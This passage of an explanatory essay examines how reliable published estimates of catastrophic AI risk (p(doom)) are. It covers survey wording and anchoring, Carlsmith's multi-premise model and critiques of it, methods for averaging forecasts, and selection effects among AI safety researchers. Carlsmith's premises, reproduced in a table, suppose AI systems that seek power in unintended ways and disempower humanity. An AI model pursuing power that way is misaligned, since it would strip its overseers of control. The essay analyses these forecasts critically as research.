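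Answers sometimes change even when the wording stays the same. The post cites two surveys, each of more than 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, that asked the same question and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. A median can jump like this when answers cluster around two values. Suppose 51 people answer 0.00001% and 50 answer 1%. The median is 0.00001%, but if one person switches to the higher answer, it becomes 1%, a 100,000-fold increase. Some of the largest swings in public surveys may therefore exaggerate how much a typical respondent changes their mind.

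### Wording and AI researchers

The effects seem much smaller among AI researchers. In 2022, the group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at the leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

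Losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to that outcome, so the narrower question should have received the lower estimate. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But a larger survey in 2023 found the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. The averages in that survey were much closer, at about 16% and 19%. Researchers tend to give round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next.

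Wording had a larger effect on dates. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When AI Impacts asked about machines fully taking over every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The gap matters for models that estimate the risk of catastrophe by a set date, such as Carlsmith's, whose first premise concerns what AI will be able to do by 2070. Since 2070 falls between the two dates, the wording could determine whether a researcher thinks very advanced AI by then is more likely than not.

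### Anchors

The examples in the institute's survey may have caused what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65. The wheel had nothing to do with Africa, but the subjects seem to have started from its number and adjusted too little.

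Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec took the idea further in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked business students whether they would buy various products for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of the students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The students had no firm idea what a keyboard was worth, so the first price was arbitrary, but once they had one, their other prices made sense in relation to it. (When Drew Fudenberg and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2012, they found much weaker effects, so the size of the effect is in doubt.)

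Forecasts about AI could be coherent in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. These figures are consistent, since they rise with time and with the speed of progress, and the 10% for AI in the rapid scenario is below the experts' 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. But someone who started with a baseless 2% and reasoned sensibly from there would produce equally consistent numbers. The comparison between scenarios may be more useful than the figures, because an expert could be wrong about both the 2% and the 10% and still be right that rapid progress makes a catastrophe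 about five times as likely.

Participants in the XPT also had anchors, because their background reading listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' median was 6% at the start and 3% at the end. One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others had treated the highest estimates on the list as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to go beyond them. That may be true of some people, but the superforecasters had the same reading and ended at 0.38%, so the list by itself can't have done much to determine the answers.

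### Would experts give steadier answers?

A natural objection to the 1-in-X result is that it came from the public. Most people have never thought about the probability of extinction, so they make up a number on the spot. Experts usually already have an opinion, and superforecasters have practiced turning opinions into probabilities. For these reasons, one of the institute's employees expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but admitted that its size had surprised the team.

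Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the reference probabilities on superforecasters or experts, and nobody seems to have published such a test. The AI Impacts results partly support the reply, since rewording the question changed researchers' medians by a factor of two. But AI Impacts always asked for percentages, so its surveys don't show what the same researchers would have answered if asked for a probability in the form "1 in X".

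The institute has at least been studying the general problem. In a 2023 post written with the institute, Avital Morris explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but overestimate them once asked to think about the event. She calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking about the probability changes the estimate. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters, with good incentives, could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and how accurate they were in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. Another idea was to ask only for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

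Karger described an early experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on events whose frequency researchers already know, such as deaths from lightning. Some ways of asking produced more accurate answers, but only a few hundred people had taken part and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. Even if it does, a format that helps people express the frequency of lightning deaths won't necessarily work for AI, where there is no existing frequency to express and people also have to work out what they think.

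Doom models avoid some of this trouble because they rarely use tiny probabilities. Carlsmith's lowest premise value is 40%, and people have much more practice with probabilities of that size, from elections, sports and rain. It would be surprising if asking for "1 in X" turned his 40% into 1 in a million. But people also give middling values when they have no idea. Someone who had not thought about AI at all could put 50% for all six premises and get 1.6%, about a third of Carlsmith's total.

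### Asking the same person twice

Carlsmith tested his model with low-end and then high-end values, and the result ranged from 1% or less to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He saw this instability as another reason not to rely on the number.

The individual values don't have to move much for this to happen. If Carlsmith had made each of the first five values ten percentage points lower and left the sixth at 95%, his total would have been 1.8%. If he had made them ten points higher, it would have been 12%, almost seven times as much. Few people could say confidently that their probability for a claim is 65% and not 55%.

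Whether the values move together also matters. Suppose each of the five goes up or down by ten percentage points at random. In 24 of the 32 possible combinations, the total stays between 3% and 8%, because some of the changes cancel out. A gloomy mood distorts the total more, since it probably raises all five values. Breaking an argument into premises therefore protects against random slips in judgment much better than against general pessimism or optimism.

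There is little evidence about other forecasters. The XPT recorded private forecasts at the beginning and final ones after months of discussion. The AI experts' median halved, and the superforecasters' fell by about a quarter, from 0.5%. Karger warns against making much of this, because the participants had heard new arguments and read the news in the meantime, and it isn't inconsistent to change an estimate for a good reason.

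A survey at Harvard has the same limitation. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave 89 people identical questionnaires before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median estimate was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. The two questionnaires can show whether the event persuaded people, but not how steady their estimates would have been without it. To measure that, researchers would have to question people twice, a few weeks apart, with no event in between. Even then, AI now changes so quickly that news in those weeks might give people good reason to change their estimates.

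### How far apart informed people are

Experts' estimates vary very widely. According to Rose Hadshar's account, only about 30 of the XPT's 169 forecasters were AI experts. The middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference. Apart from two very low outliers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty.

The superforecasters' answers were even more scattered, at least as ratios. Their highest estimate was 100 billion times their lowest, excluding zeros. But hardly any decision would depend on whether the right answer was 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion. Although these differ by a factor of a million, a forecaster who gives either one means that it won't happen. The experts' range from 0.25% to 12% matters more, because a government might act very differently at each end.

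The AI experts' answers were also more scattered for 2030 than for 2100, again measured as ratios. The 2030 answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Most of the experts thought extinction within eight years was so unlikely that they had to choose among tiny numbers, where answers can easily differ by a few zeros.

Seven forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Some of these forecasters may have rounded down. If they meant zero literally, no evidence could change their minds, because the standard rule for updating a probability multiplies it by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Similarly, a zero for any premise of a doom model would make the total zero. A zero forecast hardly affects a median, though, since 0% and 0.0001% both count as one answer near the bottom.

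Later, the institute brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views to see whether they would agree given more time. Karger put the worried group's estimate at 25% and the skeptics' at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and he thinks they understood one another's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely moved closer.

The two groups agreed about one step. The institute asked whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. Such close agreement between opponents would be surprising if people made up their values. The groups disagreed about other things, including how soon AI would become dangerous. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population, at 30%, and the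 worried group put it at 40%.

### Noisy or arbitrary?

The public's estimates of extinction are close to arbitrary. Many respondents believe extinction is unlikely, but the number they write down seems to depend mostly on the survey form. The values that go into a model like Carlsmith's are noisy instead, meaning that they scatter around something the person believes. Carlsmith's central estimate moved by a factor of ten, but it never reached 1 in a million or 90%, and he could explain each premise value at length.

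By that standard, his values do badly on consistency but don't fail outright, while experts' forecasts clearly fail the test of agreement. But disagreement is weaker evidence of arbitrariness than it seems, because two people can disagree even when each has firm reasons and gives the same answer every time. One of them can be wrong without being arbitrary. Rewording is the hardest check to judge, because it moved researchers' forecasts of catastrophe only a little, but nobody has tried on them the change in wording that had an enormous effect on the public's answers.

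Forecasters can manage noise by averaging several attempts or reporting a range. Karger advises people who use the XPT's figures to run their calculation with 0.3% and again with 3%, and to be cautious if the decision changes. The invented policy in the previous section broke even at a risk of about 0.06%, so it is worth its cost at both of Karger's values and at the lowest and highest of Carlsmith's day-to-day estimates.

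Bias from the answer format is harder to deal with, because it shifts everyone's answers in the same direction and averaging can't remove it. If asking for "1 in X" lowered the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of 100, a much smaller reduction than the public's, the median would be 0.03%, and the same policy would no longer be worth the money.

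## How much does the answer depend on the way the numbers are combined?

With the same beliefs about AI, a forecaster could reach different estimates of the probability of catastrophe depending on how she divides up the argument and combines the numbers. Suppose she is cautious and gives 80% to any premise she thinks is likely. If she multiplies the probabilities, her estimate is 51% with three premises (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 26% with six.

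Splitting a premise shouldn't change the total. If she splits an 80% premise into two equally likely parts, she should give each part about 89%, because 89% of 89% is roughly 80%. But 89% may sound overconfident to her, and if she writes 80% again, the total falls even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that Trump's overall chance was at most 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's values implied at most a 25% chance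 of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was too low. A better criticism is that Silver should have estimated the last two stages by imagining a world in which Trump had already got through the first four, because he would then be a much stronger candidate than he seemed in August 2015. If Silver had given him a 75% chance of getting through the last two stages together, the total would have been 4.7%, which is still low but three times what Silver got by multiplying six values of 50%.

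*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's reasons why people make this mistake. Some people forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages happened. Others remember, but underestimate how surprised they would be if those stages did happen. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities. Someone who wants a low answer can keep adding stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

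The biased coin from the discussion of false precision, which favors an unknown side 90% of the time, shows how large the error can get. Before the first toss, each toss has a 50% chance of heads, so simply multiplying gives a 1.6% chance of six heads in a row. The real chance is about 27%, because the coin has a 50% chance of favoring heads, and if it does, six heads will come up 53% of the time. Premises about AI could share a hidden cause in the same way. If governments turn out to be incompetent, for example, they will probably fail both to prevent a dangerous release and to contain the damage.

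Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived, and Yudkowsky had called the calculation "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones. He had also decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, and he wanted it to be high enough. He admitted that in his first attempt he had listed so many "other" ways to fail that they came to 75%.

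Kaufman thinks splitting a forecast into stages usually helps. He points out that businesses estimate how many customers they will gain by multiplying the rates at which people pass each step, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can measure those rates and soon find out if one is wrong, which nobody can do with Carlsmith's premises.

### Carlsmith's precautions

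Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he wrote his report and listed three ways it might affect him. He might not fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises had come true. He might be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise would lower his final estimate. The catastrophe might also happen even if one of his premises were false, which makes his estimate a lower bound. For instance, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

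Carlsmith also defends his method by arguing that a model with very few premises, or a single overall guess, can hide how many things must happen for AI to take over. Someone asked for the chance of a takeover by 2070 may picture one vivid story and forget that it requires companies to release the system and everyone else to fail to stop it. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

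As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and got 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from his six. He admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He gave the second premise of the short version 35% and the third 20%, where his original values imply 32% and about 25%. To find out how much the number of premises matters, researchers would have to give the two versions to different people.

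### Critics who think the models err low

Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put his own values into the three-premise version.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them. | 65% | 85% |
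| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 35% | 95% |
| Systems of the second kind disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from the format. People who try to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability near 50%. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. But if the format had determined his answer, his short version should have given a probability about eight times higher than his long one. It gave a slightly lower one.

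Soares then tested himself, expecting his answer to fall if he used all six premises. It fell by about a tenth, to 69%, even though he was on guard against the fallacy. With either answer, the two men are more than 60 percentage points apart, so most of their disagreement must be about AI itself.

Soares thinks few AI systems will be capable of causing a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so humanity probably won't get a smaller disaster as a warning. He also doubts that humanity would learn much from one, given how little governments did about dangerous virus research after COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl, had drawn a strong reaction. But he had some sympathy with the first point and was considering revising his fifth premise because of it. This may partly explain why he later raised his overall estimate to more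 than 10%, although revising only the fifth premise would have meant raising its probability from 40% to about 80%.

Soares also objects that in Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, while humanity survives if any one of them fails. He reverses this by supposing that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, *and* researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares says these aren't his own numbers.) Moderate answers therefore favor survival in one model and catastrophe in the other.

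Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. If people had a 20% chance of surviving when not all three were met, the total chance of survival would be 38%. Soares's reversed argument can therefore leave out alternative routes to an outcome, just as Carlsmith's can. A modeler can also go wrong by listing too many routes. Someone who thinks of ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity, and cautiously gives each a 10% chance, gets a 65% chance that humanity is destroyed.

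Carlsmith thinks it is sometimes right to multiply probabilities along a long chain of conditions. Multiplying is the right way to assess a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, for example. He thinks arguments have a natural number of separate conditions, and that finding them takes judgment. When a common cause connects several premises, he would make that cause a premise of its own. In his view, the difficulty of controlling AI has little to do with how soon it arrives or how well governments respond. The most likely connection he could think of was that Yudkowsky might be right about things in general.

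Eli Lifland, a leading member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, also reviewed the report and thought its framing would lower people's estimates. The report encourages readers to imagine a particular AI system trying to take over and to ask how likely it is to succeed. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a situation in which nobody releases such a system. The difference matters if many organizations can build dangerous AI. Suppose each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over. The chance that at least one of them does so is 64%.

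Carlsmith answered that planning for good outcomes would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse AI that obeys them. Lifland agreed that this would make the project harder, but still thought a forecaster needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Lifland's values for the six premises multiply to 30%. They match Carlsmith's on the first and last premises, so the sixfold difference comes from the middle four.

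Soares and Lifland think that models like Carlsmith's underestimate the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they overestimate it. Anyone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% because his method is flawed still has to say whether the flaw makes that figure too high or too low.

### Averaging people who disagree

A modeler who consults several people also has to choose how to pool their answers. If one reviewer puts the risk at 50% and another puts it at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 25%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 2.2%. The same two answers can therefore produce reported risks that differ by a factor of eleven.

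The highest estimates influence an arithmetic mean most, and the lowest influence a geometric mean most. If the second reviewer lowered her estimate to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would stay at 25% but the geometric mean would drop to 0.22%. If she said zero, as six superforecasters did in the XPT, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the first reviewer's estimate was.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if you are sure that one reviewer is right but have no idea which. You have an even chance of facing a 50% risk or a 0.1% risk, which makes 25% overall. The case for a geometric mean is better when both reviewers are well informed and each knows something the other doesn't, so that the truth may lie between their estimates. But geometric means can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%, even though catastrophe must either happen or not. The reviewers' estimates of the chance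 of avoiding catastrophe are 50% and 99.9%, which have a geometric mean of 71%. Adding the 2.2% geometric mean for catastrophe gives only 73%.

Forecasters can avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 0.1% to odds of 1/999. The geometric mean of these odds converts back to a probability of 3.1%, which is still far below 25%, but the chances of the two outcomes now add up to 100%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (log-odds) gives the same answer.

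### "Dissolving" the risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* puts the risk from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, and the choice of average accounts for much of this surprising conclusion. Its author, whose background is in health economics, entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund's own central estimate was 15% if someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental tasks).

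The author adapted Carlsmith's model to the Future Fund's question and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for six conditional probabilities. They answered on the assumption that AGI would exist. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, fairly close to the average of 23.2% when respondents estimated the overall risk directly.

Then the author ran 5,000 simulations. For each one, a spreadsheet picked a random respondent's answer to the first question, a random respondent's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six values. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low results were common because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of all the results,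 calculated from odds.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens when many calculations suggest there should be plenty. The essay quotes Scott Alexander's explanation that if God tossed a coin to decide whether to make ten billion alien civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

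Several readers objected that this reasoning doesn't carry over to a risk. The number of civilizations and the chance that there are any at all are different quantities, so the average of one can mislead us about the other. But if a coin toss decides whether the risk from AI is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is simply 18%. The essay's own results show the problem. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, which is already more than 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulated results was 9.65%. (The 18.7% is higher still, apparently because the author had pooled the answers to each question as odds before multiplying them.)

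Mixing different respondents' answers is also a problem because it breaks the connection between each person's answers. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to both steps of a two-step model and another gives 10% to both. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either respondent lowers the average to 25%.

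The author accepts that the result depends on a model in which every step has to happen, and thinks the spread of outcomes matters more than any average. The author therefore recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, especially on whether people could contain a misaligned AI. The simulations are weak evidence for this advice, though it may be good, because disagreement among 42 people doesn't show that about half of the worlds we might live in are safe.

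### One blogger's two estimates

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (June 2025), the blogger Liam Robins went through eleven claims that people use to reject the argument for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. The claims were collected by Liron Shapira, who runs the Doom Debates podcast. Robins gave most of them probabilities and combined these into a 30.63% chance of doom, which he called his inside view.

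He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI companies and governments weren't acting as if they were in danger. The three factors multiply to 0.09, which gave a result of 2.76%. He soon raised his inside view to 37.5%, which raised the result to 3.38%.

A reader pointed out that these factors limited the answer to 9%. Even if the eleven claims had convinced Robins that doom was certain, his method would have put its probability at only 9%. He called the numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. If he had applied the same three factors to the odds, he would have got 5.1%, and the limit would have disappeared. He revised some of the factors during a debate with Shapira and raised his estimate to 8%, according to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles at the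 End*.

By August 2026 the estimate was about five times its 2025 level. In the new post, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reported an inside view of 42.22%. He had become more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040 and less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness, but he was more optimistic that people would notice a dangerous system in time. He also dropped two of his three reductions and handled the superforecasters differently. Their latest median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so he took an ordinary weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their figure and 40% on his own:

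0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The new inside view accounts for very little of the increase, as Robins says himself. Other ways of combining the same two inputs give quite different answers.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Multiply the inside view by the three factors from 2025 | 3.8% |
| Average the log-odds, with 60% of the weight on superforecasters | 4.9% |
| Ordinary average, with 80% of the weight on superforecasters | 9.1% |
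| Ordinary average, with 60% of the weight on superforecasters | 17.4% |

Robins says that he gave superforecasters 80% of the weight in 2025, and he admits that 60% is "largely arbitrary". He also mentions that he could have made the adjustment logarithmically. He has reasons for trusting superforecasters less than before. They had given AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems achieved it that July. But this tells him to lower the weight, not where to stop. (Nor do the two inputs describe quite the same event, since the superforecasters were asked about the death of at least a tenth of humanity.)

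The two decimal places in 17.42% are therefore meaningless, because an equally defensible way of averaging would have given less than a third of that figure. Readers know this only because Robins published his inputs and his method. If he had just announced that his p(doom) had gone from about 3% to about 17%, most of them would have assumed that he had learned something alarming about AI.

### When the model itself is wrong

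Every doom model could also contain a mistake that its author hasn't noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. They were interested in claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the safety reports for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. A report like that gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. To get the probability of disaster overall, we also have to consider the case in which the argument is flawed:

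P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

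Ord and his co-authors divide possible mistakes into errors of theory, of modeling and of calculation. Even simple calculations go wrong surprisingly often. They estimate from hospital studies that staff give patients the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. Carlsmith's arithmetic fits on one line, so an error there is unlikely. He could still be wrong in theory, if capable AI systems don't tend to seek power, or in modeling, if his premises leave out an important route to disaster.

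Suppose a model puts the risk at 5%, and you are 70% confident in the model. You also need a fallback, which is the risk you would expect if the model were flawed. If your fallback is 1%, the total is 3.8% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1%). If it is 15%, the total is 8%. Doubting a model therefore raises the estimate if the fallback is higher than the model's answer, and lowers it if the fallback is lower. You can't get the fallback from the model itself, so it has to come from another model or an overall guess.

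Readers can also easily count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith writes that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that he tried to allow for this when he chose the probabilities of his premises. A reader who lowers Carlsmith's 5% estimate for the same reason would be repeating his adjustment.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong makes the most difference to people who think the risk is tiny, as Ord and colleagues emphasize. Suppose someone's argument puts the risk from AI at 0.01%. If they are 90% sure of the argument and would put the risk at 1% if it were wrong, they should report about 0.11%, eleven times the original figure.

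## Why would the people who build these models be unusually worried?

Near the end of his report, Carlsmith gives a reason to distrust his own numbers. He writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk, who are also his friends and colleagues, are "*heavily* selected" for being worried about it. He adds in a footnote that the same is true of him, since he chose to write the report and to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct, and he tried "hazily" to allow for it when he chose his probabilities.

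His acknowledgments give some idea of the circle he meant. He thanks 22 people for input on earlier versions, among them Soares, Yudkowsky and Hubinger. He also thanks Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, who count as skeptics within the field. But Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, quotes a teammate who points out that both men still think AI is a very big deal. If they are the skeptics, the field's views must be far from ordinary opinion.

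This modeler selection effect could push the published estimates up without anyone lying or reasoning badly.

### Who enters the field

Suppose 1,000 people read the case for AI risk, and afterwards 700 put the risk at 1%, 200 at 10% and 100 at 50%. Suppose also that each reader's chance of going to work on AI risk equals their estimate, so someone who says 10% has a 10% chance of doing so.

| Estimate | Readers | Readers who join |
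|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 77 |
| Average estimate | 7.7% | 35% |

A journalist who polled the field would find an average of 35%, even though nobody had changed their mind or argued in bad faith. The median rises even more, from 1% among all readers to 50% among those who joined the field.

The size of the effect depends on how much the readers disagree. Under this rule, the average in the field is

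m + v/m

where m is the average among all readers and v is the variance, a measure of how spread out their estimates are. Here that gives 0.077 + 0.021/0.077, or about 0.35. If all 1,000 readers had said 7.7%, the variance would be zero and the field would have the same average as everyone else. Informed people disagree enormously about AI risk, so selection could have a large effect on it.

The effect is probably smaller than in the example, because people also take jobs for reasons unrelated to their p(doom). If the salary or the interesting problems made every reader 10 percentage points more likely to join, 177 would join, and their average p(doom) would be 20%.

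Some other motives for joining the field don't weaken the effect, though. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* describes how its author had skills in mathematics and computer science that offered wealth, fun, respect and power, but still wanted a sense of meaning. The author thinks this desire made AI safety seem more important than it was. Someone who joins the field to do something meaningful has a reason to hope that the danger is real.

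In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection affects AI researchers in general, because people enter the field partly out of a belief that AI can change the world and then work among colleagues who reinforce it. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally fear that it will change the world for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect selection among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism. But the XPT superforecasters' median was only 0.38%. Either selection had little effect on them, or less selected forecasters would have given an even lower figure.

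### Who keeps reading

Selection can begin before anyone applies for a job. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell considers how people investigate an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments and may judge them somewhat better or worse than they are. Those who aren't impressed stop. The others raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because the doubters left before hearing them. Trammell concludes that if people chosen at random had to hear all the arguments, most would not be persuaded.

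He finds a more disturbing version when a claim rests on a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose an argument has five steps, and 80% of people would accept each one, independently of the others. Only 33% would accept all five. But whichever step a skeptic rejects, four out of five people think she is wrong about it. Believers can therefore feel very secure, because they know a popular answer to every objection, even though two thirds of people would reject at least one step.

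Sempere has heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer has their own peculiar reason for rejecting the case for doom, and that the only way to win people over is to talk to them one at a time. Trammell's account would explain this, but the same thing would happen if the argument were sound and people misunderstood it in many different ways.

The Forecasting Research Institute's long debate between worried people and skeptics came fairly close to Trammell's imagined test. The skeptics heard the deeper arguments and were not persuaded, as he would expect. But the institute had chosen them because they were skeptics, and the worried participants barely changed their views either.

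The arguments may also be a biased sample. Sempere writes that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments for AI risk, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. His teammate compares this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents. Even a fair-minded reader of the published arguments will tend to find the defenders more convincing. A neuroscientist who hears the case for doom and thinks the risk is one in a million will go back to studying brains. Her first objections may sound weak, but they might become much stronger if she spent years on them.

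A commenter under Sempere's essay replied that the field is old and people have put a lot of work into both sides. An unequal search matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because people have probably found the most important ones by then. This is reasonable, but the commenter concedes that skeptics have worked less deeply, closer to what people do for an editorial or an argument at the office. Skeptics may therefore have found most of their best objections without developing them very far.

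### Hiring, money and status

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community maintains itself. They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers online forums about how AI will shape humanity's future. She takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time. The researchers say many real careers look roughly like this. A student who never came to share the community's worry about AI would have had little reason to take the later steps.

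Ahmed and her colleagues examine four parts of this culture: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a frightening forecast may attract people who then produce the next one. They describe how the community works but don't measure whether its members' estimates are too high.

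Employers have sensible reasons to hire people who are already worried. In *casebash's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, casebash argues that funders have less reason to support a safety organization when its staff leave for work that speeds up AI development, so employers should be more careful about whom they hire. This would help them keep to their mission, but it would also make agreement among their staff weaker evidence that the worry is justified.

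Funders can select people in the same way. A philanthropist who gives because AI frightens her will probably prefer applicants who take the danger seriously, and for years the field depended heavily on one donor. But according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. Civil servants and investors have biases too, though they have less reason to favor people with a high p(doom).

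Narayanan and Kapoor also think the AI safety community is a bit insular and rewards high estimates. They say claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show identity and commitment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which let them avoid academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

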